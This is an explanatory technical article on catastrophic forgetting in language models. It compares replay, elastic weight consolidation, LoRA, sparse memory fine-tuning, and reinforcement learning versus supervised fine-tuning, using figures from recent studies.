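Some apparent losses in large models are also really changes in how the models answer. Harmon and colleagues found that a model trained on code might answer a question about a US president and then add a program, sometimes with the answer inside the program. Other models gave a number when the test required an option's letter. Better prompts or grading can recover some of these answers. Similarly, some of the gains after instruction tuning probably come from better access to knowledge the model already had.

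However, internal features may not survive either. Gido van de Ven told the 2025 seminar that the loss of features can look small in absolute terms, but relative to how much the network had learned from the task, it tends to be as catastrophic as the loss in the answers. Whatever the cause, someone using the model with ordinary prompts gets worse answers.

### Do larger models forget less?

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues found that they did in most comparisons, but cite a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues in which larger models forgot more over a series of fine-tuning tasks. Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect. Smaller models lost more of their ability in mathematics and in citing sources, but size made no clear difference to how much multilingual ability the models lost.

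The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. Harmon and colleagues count lost questions as a share of the whole test, while CapTrack measures change relative to the original score. If a large model falls from 80% to 72% and a small one from 40% to 35%, the large model has lost more points (8 against 5) but a smaller share of its original score (10% against 12.5%).

The training recipes also differed. Harmon and colleagues mostly compared published models, whose developers may have used different data and settings for each size. Thede and colleagues used one training configuration for every model, which isolates the effect of size better but may suit some models more than others. To settle the question, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same data, tune the settings for each, and compare how much the models forget when they have improved equally on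 the new task.

### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also leave a network unable to learn new things, which is called loss of plasticity. This is a problem even when the network doesn't need to remember old tasks. In the accuracy table, forgetting lowers accuracy within a column, while loss of plasticity lowers it along the diagonal when tasks are equally difficult.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed that a network can gradually lose its ability to learn new tasks. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row. In each, it had to tell two kinds of ImageNet pictures apart, such as cats and houses. The network trained on 1,200 pictures per task and was then tested on 200 new ones. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear network, which has no intermediate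 layers, or worse.

A second experiment ruled out forgetting as the explanation. The network learned to recognise five kinds of objects, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training on all the earlier kinds. It ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained on all 100 from scratch. In a third experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its environment had not changed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode.

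Many units in these networks had become dormant, meaning they almost never produced any output. In a common design, a unit outputs zero whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is negative. If that happens for every example, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, so training on those examples can't revive it. Other units had become nearly identical, and in the robot experiments the weights kept growing. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that deep networks made only of linear layers do not lose plasticity, which suggests that nonlinear units are part of the cause. But linear networks can't learn complex features, so removing the nonlinear units is not a practical solution.

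Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which adds a small amount of random renewal to ordinary training. The program keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness:

u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w_out|

Here h is the unit's output and w_out are its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or has little influence on the next layer. From time to time, the program picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit does not change the network's output at first. It also protects the new unit from replacement until it has had time to learn. In the experiment with 100 kinds of objects, replacing about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates eliminated the loss of plasticity.

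Simpler methods that keep weights small also helped. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, and some other standard techniques made the problem worse. In a test on handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, but even the largest lost some.

Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models, because the many training runs required would have cost too much. They also note that plasticity may not decline over a small number of tasks. Thomson's gains show that a large model can still learn after pretraining and post-training, but that is only a few stages of training. A model that trained on new data every night would pass its 2,000th update in less than six years, and nobody has shown that a large model would still learn well after that many updates.

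## How can new training be kept from erasing old skills?

In the two-weight example, the weights (1, 0) solve both tasks, but training on task B alone stops at (1, 0.5), which makes the answer on task A wrong. To reach a solution like (1, 0), a developer can mix old examples into the new training or penalise changes to the weights that old tasks depend on. Another approach is to train only a few of the existing weights, or to add new weights and train only those.

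### Replay

Replay means training on old examples together with new ones. Adding task A's example to task B's makes the loss in the two-weight model ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + ½(w₁ − 1)², which is zero only at (1, 0). Training ends at this point whatever the share of old examples, but the share affects how quickly it gets there. With a 10% share, the slowest part of the error shrinks about half as fast as with a 50% share.

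Replaying a small share of old data also works for much larger models. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) continued training models pretrained on 300 billion tokens, using either newer English text or German text. They raised the learning rate (the size of the training steps) again at the start, which helps a model learn the new data but also makes it forget more. With 5% replay for English and 25% for German, a model with 405 million weights did about as well on average as one trained from scratch on all the data. A model with 10 billion weights also matched retraining, but they tested it only on the English data.

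The survey by Chen and colleagues reports that including 5–15% old data in the new training mix consistently preserves general abilities, though the best share varies. Some developers use more. DeepSeek used 30% when training a model on 6 trillion further tokens, according to Ibrahim and colleagues.

If the developer keeps all the new data and adds old data until it makes up a share ρ of the training mix, the number of training steps is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ). A 25% replay share therefore takes a third more compute, and a 50% share doubles the compute. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares using that extra compute for replay with using it for a larger model. In experiments with up to 6 billion weights and 100 billion tokens per language, 25% replay was a better use of compute than a larger model, but going from 25%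 to 50% was not.

The same study also tested a way to align the gradients of different batches, so that the dot product g_A · g_B would be positive more often. Every 500 batches, the training program moved the weights nine-tenths of the way back to their earlier values, which added almost no computation. With 25% replay, the largest model averaged 76.8 on three benchmarks, compared with 72.6 for a model trained on all the languages at once.

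Replaying pre-training data can also improve the new skill. In small models, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that it could help as much as multiplying the new task's data by 1.87 (*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*). In models with 8 billion weights, it improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and answers to questions in Basque by 2%.

However, replaying old data can make a model worse on some subjects. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 billion weights on 114 monthly collections of web pages, from 2013 to 2024. They reported each model's loss minus that of a model trained from scratch on all the months, so lower is better. Without replay, this excess loss was 0.082 on older months. When half of the tokens used in each month's training came from earlier months, it fell to 0.007, while the excess loss on the current month rose from −0.011 to 0.007.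 But replay made the models worse at predicting the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, because it gave more weight to pages from before the library existed.

### When the old data are unavailable

Many developers start from an open model whose training data is secret. They can replay similar public data instead. Kotha and Liang, for example, used a public web collection in place of the unreleased data behind Meta's Llama models.

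Another option is to have the model write its own replay data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, gave a small Llama model nothing but the marker that begins a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a medical article or a computer program. They then trained it on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, with the loss

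L = L_new + λ · KL(original‖new)

The second term measures how far the new model's predictions on the replayed text have moved from the original's. Adding this term almost entirely prevented forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, whether the text came from the model or from a public collection. Ordinary next-token training on the public collection caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this training forces the model to learn another body of text, whereas the KL term only keeps its predictions from changing.

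Replay still needs a model with spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained tiny models with 6 million weights on English, then on Spanish. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 per weight could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. This matters because developers often train small models for a very long time to make them cheap to run.

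The Verilog test used a Llama model with only about a billion weights, and its three benchmarks could miss many lost skills. The method is also harder to apply to multimodal models, because a model that takes images as input but outputs only text cannot generate old images to replay.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses the old data once, to measure how much each weight matters, and then no longer needs it. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed training on task B with the loss

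L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on task A, Fᵢ is the weight's importance to task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, like a spring that is stiffer for more important weights.

The measure of importance is Fisher information, which describes how much a small change in a weight affects the model's predictions:

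Fᵢ = E[ (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)² ]

To estimate a weight's Fisher information, a program takes inputs from the old task, draws answers from the model's own predictions, and calculates how steeply the log probability of each answer changes with the weight. It then averages the squares of these slopes. Near a minimum of the loss, this average equals the curvature, which determines how fast the loss rises as the weight moves away.

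*A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines the full Fisher information matrix as having an entry for every pair of weights, which comes to a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) therefore keeps only the diagonal, which has one value per weight.

The two-weight model shows what this shortcut loses. Treat its answer as the centre of a bell curve with a variance of 1. For task A's input (1, 1), every entry of the full matrix is then 1. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the two weights, the penalties are

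- full: (λ/2) · (Δ₁ + Δ₂)²
- diagonal: (λ/2) · (Δ₁² + Δ₂²)

Going from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) raises w₁ by as much as it lowers w₂, so the full penalty is zero at (1, 0) and training reaches the solution to both tasks. With the diagonal penalty and λ = 1, training stops at (0.75, 0.5), where the answer is 0.75 on task B and 1.25 on task A, an error of 0.25 on each. Changing λ only shifts error from one task to the other, leaving the total at 0.5, because the diagonal doesn't capture that lowering w₂ can make up for raising w₁.

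In a large network, many different weight settings can solve a new task, so one of them may lie close to the old weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. With ordinary training, the network lost its skill at the earlier tasks, and an equal penalty on changing every weight kept it from learning the new ones properly. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which gives a larger penalty to weights that matter more for old tasks, let the network learn new tasks while largely keeping the old. EWC also let one network learn several Atari games in turn, though it had a few separate weights for each game and replayed recent experience.

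In the tests by Li and colleagues, EWC reduced the excess loss on older months from 0.082 to 0.055, while half replay reduced it to 0.007. Replay also did slightly better on the current month (0.007 against 0.011), so EWC did not make up for its weaker protection by learning new material better. Chen and colleagues note that methods relying on such penalties alone are rare for large language models, partly because measuring the importance of billions of weights takes a lot of computation and partly because many developers now train only small added modules.

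### Training fewer weights, or separate ones

Training fewer weights doesn't necessarily prevent forgetting. If a developer freezes w₂ in the two-weight model, training on task B still moves w₁ to 1, and the answer on task A is as wrong as when both weights are trained. The weights that change must be ones the old inputs don't use. Suppose the inputs had a third feature, equal to 1 in task B and 0 in task A, with its own weight w₃ starting at 0. Training only w₃ would raise it to 0.5, which corrects the answer on B without changing the answer on A.

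Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them, called an adapter. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes the change to an m × n weight matrix as the product of an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix, where the rank r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory, and a developer can store a separate adapter for each task. Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, but while it is active, it can affect the answer to any input, including inputs from old tasks.

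Experiments give conflicting results on how well LoRA protects old skills. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models that continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code scored 0.617 on tests of earlier abilities with LoRA and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. When the training data was mathematics, the scores were almost the same (0.616 and 0.613). *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA usually forgets less, but can forget more with some settings even when both methods learn the new task equally well. In a mathematics experiment by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. LoRA's small number of trainable weights limits how much new information it can store.

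### Sparse memory fine-tuning

A more selective approach is to look for weights that the new material uses but older material rarely uses. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried this on a model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced part of one layer with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses the slot, and a value, which is a list of 1,024 numbers. For each token, the model makes four lookups, each of which finds the 32 slots whose keys best match the current input and combines their values.

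During fine-tuning, the program counts how often each slot comes up in the current batch and compares this with 1,000 batches of general web text. The score of slot i is

score(i) = (share of this batch's lookups that go to slot i) · log( 1,001 / (n(i) + 1) )

where n(i) is the number of web batches that use the slot. Search engines use the same formula, TF-IDF, to find words that are typical of one document. A slot used in all 1,000 web batches scores log(1,001/1,001) = 0, however often the new batch uses it. For a slot used in only nine of them, the logarithm is 4.6. The program updates the values of the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

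Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, using a batch of paraphrases for each fact and updating 500 slots per batch. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, and scored its answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Method | Drop in F1 on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
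| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. The percentages, however, are relative to a low starting score, an F1 of about 0.14 for the ordinary model. The methods also used different training algorithms, each chosen to suit the method. When LoRA was trained with the sparse method's algorithm, it kept an F1 of 0.09 on the old questions but reached only 0.58 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the sparse method. The sparse method also forgot the least when all three methods used the other algorithm, so the choice of algorithm explains only part of the gap.

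Updating every slot that a batch used caused more forgetting, and so did choosing slots only by their use in that batch. Lin and colleagues found that a fact typically involved 100 to 500 slots, although updating 25 was sometimes enough for the model to answer correctly.

Facts are a favourable case because a system could look them up in a database. Lin and colleagues have not shown that the method works for skills such as programming, which may depend on weights that many tasks share. Their model was also pretrained with its memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already pretrained models and reports fast learning of new facts with minimal forgetting.

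### FOREVER: replay timed by change in the weights

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, combine replay, a penalty and LoRA adapters. They keep 2% of each old task's examples and replay them at growing intervals, much as a student might review vocabulary after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days. For the model, a "day" is a fixed amount of change in its trainable weights:

one day = Σ ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖ over the first 24 training steps of a task

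A day, the period between replays, takes 24 steps at first and 48 if the steps later shrink to half their initial size. Replay is therefore more frequent while the weights are changing quickly. In one test, the loss on old tasks rose about seven times as fast in the first 60 steps of a new task as it did after 240 steps. During replay, a penalty also pulls the weights towards their values at the end of the previous task, and this pull is stronger when recent steps have been large.

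Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 600 million weights on 15 language tasks in a row. They compared several methods, all using LoRA. One, O-LoRA, gives each task its own adapter and penalises overlap between the adapters.

| Method | Final average score | Average change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.2 | −27.4 |
| O-LoRA | 23.7 | −17.5 |
| EWC | 32.9 | −18.6 |
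| Replay at fixed intervals | 34.7 | −14.5 |
| FOREVER | 42.1 | −2.9 |
| Training on all tasks together | 48.2 | – |

Growing intervals did help. With the same amount of replay, they scored 42.5 on one ordering of the tasks, compared with 40.9 for equal intervals and 37.2 for shrinking ones. Doubling the interval each time scored 42.3, so copying the exact pattern from human memory hardly matters. Measuring the intervals by how much the weights changed, instead of by training steps, added 1.2 points.

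The number of stored examples had a larger effect than the timing of replay. Keeping 50% of the old data instead of 2% raised FOREVER's score from 42.5 to 46.4. An earlier method that spaced its replay by training steps scored 43.0 with 10% of the data, more than FOREVER with 2%. Good timing is most useful when a developer can store very little old data. Even with it, FOREVER lost an average of 10.8 points on earlier tasks over a long series of 30.

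### Costs, privacy and retraining from scratch

| Method | What the developer must keep | Extra compute | Privacy | Room for many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old data, usually on disk | About 5% for a 5% share, 33% for 25% | Old data stays in storage | Each old task gets a smaller share |
| Self-generated replay | The old model | Replay, plus generating the text | No stored data, but the model may repeat memorised text | Limited by the model's capacity |
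| EWC | Old weights and one importance value per weight | Measuring importance and applying the penalty | No old data after measurement | Penalties add up and restrict learning |
| Separate LoRA adapters | One small adapter per task | None; less memory than full fine-tuning | No old data | Good, if software can choose the right adapter |
| Sparse memory | A memory layer and counts of slot use | Little | Counts instead of old examples | A million slots, but tests cover few facts |
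| Retraining from scratch | All the data | The full cost of training each time | Can leave out deleted data | Limited by the model's capacity |

Disk space is cheap, so the main difficulty with replay is often getting permission to keep the old data. A hospital, for example, may have to delete patient records that a model learned from. EWC and adapters don't need the old data during later training, although the model's weights may still contain personal details from it.

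The usual standard for judging these methods is retraining from scratch on old and new data together. Li and colleagues compared continual training with retraining from scratch about every two years. The seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, while the continual run used 440 billion, or 2.6 times less compute. When half of its training data was replayed from older months and its peak learning rate fell each month, the continual run had almost the same excess loss on older months as the retrained series (−0.002 compared with −0.003). It did better on the current month (0.016 compared with 0.037), partly because the retrained models were up to two years out of date.

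The last continual model had trained on twice as many tokens as the last retrained one, because each retraining starts from scratch. When both had trained on 220 billion tokens, the continual model's excess loss on data from older months was 0.025, so reusing old weights saved compute, but each token was less effective than in retraining. The retrained models also did better on some narrower tests, including one on the documentation of NumPy, an older programming library. On 22 general benchmarks, the final retrained model averaged 50.6%, and the best of these continual runs averaged 50.1%.

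Li and colleagues did not count the cost of storing old data or removing expired data. If someone asks a developer to delete their data, removing it from the replay collection only prevents further training on it. Retraining from scratch without it also removes its influence on the weights.

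## Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

Developers can protect old skills by adding replay or penalties to the new training, and they can also choose where the training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or another model write the answers, while in reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that RL forgets less because the model learns from its own answers. The title refers to their principle that, among all the ways to solve a new task, RL is biased toward those closest to the original model.

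### Learning from the model's own answers

If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, the two methods minimize these losses:

- SFT: −E[ log π(y | x) ], where the answers y come from a fixed set of examples
- RL: −E[ A(x, y) · log π(y | x) ], where the answers y come from the model itself

E is the average over prompts and answers. A, the advantage, compares an answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, so it is positive for good answers and negative for poor ones. On-policy data is data that the current model generates.

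Suppose a model asked for a sorting program writes a correct loop 40% of the time, a correct call to a library function 10% of the time, and a faulty program 50% of the time. If we keep only its correct programs, 80% are loops and 20% are library calls. A model that learns these proportions has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 from the original. Suppose instead that all the example answers for SFT call the library function. A model that learns to always call it has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. Both models solve every problem, but the second has also stopped writing loops, a change the task didn't require.

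Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions with only correct answers, the one made by keeping just the original model's correct answers has the smallest KL(new‖original). They also prove that RL with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the solution closest to the original model that the model can represent, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. The theorem therefore explains why RL tends to stay close to the original model, but doesn't guarantee that a real model will. Learning from its own answers also limits what a model can learn, since a model that never writes a correct program gets no reward to learn from.

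### What the experiments found

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can in a simulator. The RL reward depended only on success or failure. They left out the KL penalty that developers often add to RL to keep a model near its starting point. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six benchmarks of abilities they had before this training, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

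Training that changes a model only slightly causes little forgetting, but it also teaches the model little. To compare the methods fairly, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of new-task and old-task accuracy that each method reached. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on old ones barely changed. The SFT models lost old abilities as they improved, especially in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off when SFT taught them chemistry, so using a larger model did not help here.

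To find out what determines forgetting, the researchers needed many more runs than were practical with language models, so they used a small network. They trained it to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then continued training on the digits alone. A label counted as correct if it and the digit were both even or both odd, so the network could solve the task in many ways. One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

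They measured forgetting on the clothing pictures and KL(original‖new) on the digits. The results for SFT and RL fell on a single curve, and the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, R² was 0.71. Other measures did worse in the small network. The size of the weight changes had an R² of only 0.58, even when weighted by Fisher information, the measure of importance that EWC uses. The KL measure is also practical, because it needs data only from the new task.

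### SFT with ideal labels

If staying close to the original model reduces forgetting, SFT should also forget little when its labels are close to the model's own answers. For each picture of a digit, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the probabilities over correct labels that were closest to the original network's. If the network gave a picture of an even digit a 30% chance of being 4, a 20% chance of being 8 and no chance of being another even digit, the labels would be 4 in 60% of cases and 8 in 40%. SFT on these labels forgot even less than RL.

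This is strong evidence that RL's advantage comes from its training answers and not from its loss function. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. In a separate chemistry test, an RL method that ignored wrong answers did about as well as one that learned from them, so penalizing mistakes does not explain RL's advantage either. However, the ideal labels are easy to calculate only because there are ten of them, and nobody can list every correct essay or program with its probability.

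### Old samples and fresh samples

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. They taught the models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions, or combine numbers to reach a target. The SFT answers came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points; a negative loss is an improvement.

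| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

RL used a KL penalty here, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Chen, Razin and colleagues also tried SFT on the model's own correct answers. The model still forgot a lot when they collected the answers once, before training, but Qwen models forgot little or nothing when they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This takes less compute than RL, which needs new answers at every step.

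The result with old samples complicates the account in *RL's Razor*. When a Llama model with 1 billion weights learned general knowledge from its own earlier answers, its KL divergence from the original was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after RL, even though a model's own correct answers should be the closest possible training data. The model may have fitted the particular answers in the sample too closely, which fresh samples would help to correct.

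KL divergence was also a weaker predictor of forgetting in these experiments. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, which gives a linear fit an R² of 0.27. The same small Llama had a higher KL divergence from the original model when it learned from the larger model's answers (48.4) than from its own (39.3), but it lost fewer points on other tasks (28.9 against 34.6). Chen, Razin and colleagues estimated each divergence from just 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise. KL divergence still clearly separated RL from SFT, but it did not reliably rank the two kinds of SFT.

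They also simulated training with simple probability curves, where one hump stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. SFT took probability away from the old hump, while RL moved the new hump towards its target and left the old one almost unchanged. When the target was further away, RL damaged the old hump too. This suggests that RL may cause more forgetting when a new task is very different from what the model can already do.

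### Five multimodal tasks in a row

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested RL on a harder series of tasks. Their benchmark, MRCL (Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning), combines five datasets released between May and October 2025. The tasks are answering questions about medical images, finding routes, solving geometry problems, assembling jigsaw puzzles and reading financial charts. Luo and colleagues chose recent tasks with low starting scores because a model may have seen older datasets in pretraining and so retain those skills more easily.

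Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models on the tasks one after another without replay. The table shows results for the version with 4 billion weights. GRPO and GSPO are RL methods that compare several attempts at the same prompt, and Continual Policy Optimization (CPO) is the new method they propose. The last column is calculated from the other two with the formula used for the accuracy table.

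| Method | Accuracy just after learning | Final accuracy | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.77% | 40.30% | 28.1 |
| GRPO | 59.34% | 48.46% | 13.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.67% | 52.15% | 8.2 |
| GSPO | 70.07% | 55.93% | 17.7 |
| CPO | 69.73% | 67.32% | 3.0 |

RL does not prevent forgetting, since GSPO, an RL method, lost an average of 17.7 points on the four earlier tasks. But SFT lost 28.1 points, and it also forgot more than every RL method in the 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions. These results are consistent with the claim that RL forgets less than SFT.

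However, the comparison between SFT and RL is not quite fair, because the SFT models learned to give only the answer, while the RL models wrote out their reasoning first. This difference in format may explain part of the gap.

Route finding accounts for much of the forgetting. On this task, GSPO fell from 85.85% to 43.20% and SFT from 72.79% to 5.70%. A route counts as correct only if every move is right, so a small drop in accuracy per move causes a larger drop in the score. If every route had ten moves and errors were independent, GSPO's accuracy per move would have fallen from 98.5% to 92%.

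RL also damaged abilities the model had before it learned the five tasks. On 11 outside tests, the model averaged 59.5% before training, 50.9% after GSPO and 44.9% after SFT. This conflicts more directly with *RL's Razor*, where scores on old tasks barely changed. The MRCL models learned five tasks instead of one, and those tasks may have been further from their existing abilities. An experiment that varied the number of tasks and their difficulty separately could show which matters more.

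### Measuring drift on old tasks

Luo and colleagues argue that measuring a model's drift on the new task can miss the changes that cause forgetting. The two-weight model from earlier sections shows why. The weights (1, 0.5) and (1, 0) give the same answer on the new task B, so no measurement on B can distinguish them. On the old task A, only (1, 0) gives the right answer. Drift on a new task can still help predict forgetting if it tends to rise and fall with drift on old tasks.

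For drift on the old task itself, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on the loss of performance:

|old reward − new reward| ≤ B · √( (H/2) · D )

B is the range of possible rewards and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. D is the average KL(old‖new) per token, measured on prompts from the old task and text the old model generated. If D is zero, the model's performance on the old task has not changed.

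The limit is very loose for long answers. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 2,048 tokens, as in the MRCL experiments, a D of 0.001 gives a limit slightly above 1, which guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 points would require a D of about 0.00001. A model can also change its wording a lot and still give correct answers. The limit therefore shows that a model that drifts very little on old tasks will forget little, but not that more drift must cause forgetting.

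### Does a KL penalty help?

In the 4-billion-parameter model tested by Luo and colleagues, GRPO's KL penalty, which measures drift on the current task, reduced average forgetting from 13.6 to 8.2 points and raised final accuracy from 48.46% to 52.15%. Accuracy just after learning fell by only 0.7 points. The penalized model learned route finding better, reaching 53.86% compared with 46.14%, and retained more of it. These results are more favourable to the penalty than the paper's conclusion that it "fails to mitigate forgetting" and makes the model learn less.

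In the 2-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced average forgetting from 14.5 to 8.1 points, but accuracy just after learning fell from 55.90% to 48.82%. Final accuracy was therefore lower with the penalty (42.32%) than without it (44.29%). The model forgot less partly because it learned less, reaching only 25.92% on route finding with the penalty, compared with 54.78% without it. The paper reports no such comparison for the 8-billion-parameter model. The evidence supports the paper's narrower claim that the penalty does not consistently improve final accuracy.

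Luo and colleagues also write that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal attributed RL's advantage partly to this penalty. But Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language and robot models without such a penalty, and used KL divergence only to measure how much the models had changed.

### Continual Policy Optimization

Calculating D requires old prompts and text from the old model, which a developer may no longer have. CPO instead penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. After each task, the program finds these weights in each part of the network and adds them to a protected set, S. It selects the top 2.5% in the two larger models and the top 10% in the smallest. While training on the next task, it adds this penalty to the RL loss:

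(λ / |S|) · Σ |θₖ − θₖ*|, summed over the weights k in S

Here θₖ* is the value of weight k at the end of the previous task, |S| is the number of protected weights, and λ is 100. CPO uses a weight's movement as a proxy for its importance, on the reasoning that weights with high Fisher information tend to receive larger updates. It doesn't need old data or a separate calculation of Fisher information.

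Protecting randomly chosen weights gave the 4-billion-parameter model a final accuracy of 56.15%, hardly better than GSPO's 55.93%, so the choice of weights matters. The form of the penalty also matters, since penalizing squared changes, as EWC does, gave only 57.36%, compared with 67.32% for CPO. A squared penalty is very weak near the old value, so it allowed small changes to many protected weights, while CPO's penalty kept most of them almost fixed. This is a problem for the theory behind CPO, because the approximation that Luo and colleagues derive from KL divergence uses squared changes.

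After CPO training, the same model averaged 64.3% on the outside tests, above its original 59.5%, though its score on one test of real-world photographs fell from 68.2% to 49.4%. CPO was much less effective in the smallest model, where forgetting averaged 14.4 points, compared with 18.5 under GSPO.

### Self-distillation: on-policy learning without rewards

RL needs a way to score answers, but developers often have only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a method for learning from such examples that still uses the model's own answers. One copy of the model, the student, sees only the question and writes an answer. Another copy, the teacher, also sees an example answer and assigns probabilities to each possible next token as the student's answer proceeds. Training then brings the student's probabilities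 closer to the teacher's:

L = KL( π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

where x is the question and c is the example answer. In practice, the opposite direction of KL divergence worked better. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves during training without changing abruptly.

The method relies on in-context learning, since the teacher has to use the example well without just copying it. On a tool-use task, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights was right 42% of the time without examples and 100% with them. The perfect score is not very surprising, because each example showed the correct tool call. More importantly, the teacher stayed closer to the original model than a model trained with SFT did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

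The table compares this model after SFT and after self-distillation. Before training, it averaged 65.5% on the six benchmarks of older abilities.

| New skill | New-skill accuracy, SFT | New-skill accuracy, self-distillation | Older abilities, SFT | Older abilities, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
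| Medical questions | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

With self-distillation, the model learned more and forgot much less than with SFT on all three skills. When it learned the skills in sequence, it kept the earlier ones with self-distillation but lost them with SFT. Training the student on answers the teacher had written in advance worked less well, which again suggests that learning from the model's own answers helps.

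Self-distillation can also preserve a model's reasoning. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained a reasoning model on medical examples that contained no written reasoning. SFT shortened the model's responses and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%. SFT on answers without reasoning can therefore especially harm a reasoning model, which is another reason to be cautious about comparing SFT with RL on MRCL.

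Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. In a model with 3 billion weights, it did worse than SFT on the chemistry questions because the model was too weak at in-context learning to be a good teacher. It beat SFT by 4 points with 7 billion weights and by 7 points with 14 billion. It was also hard to use self-distillation to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. The sequence covered only three skills, all in text, so a longer multimodal series such as MRCL would be a harder test.

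## Can a deployed model go on learning while it is in use?

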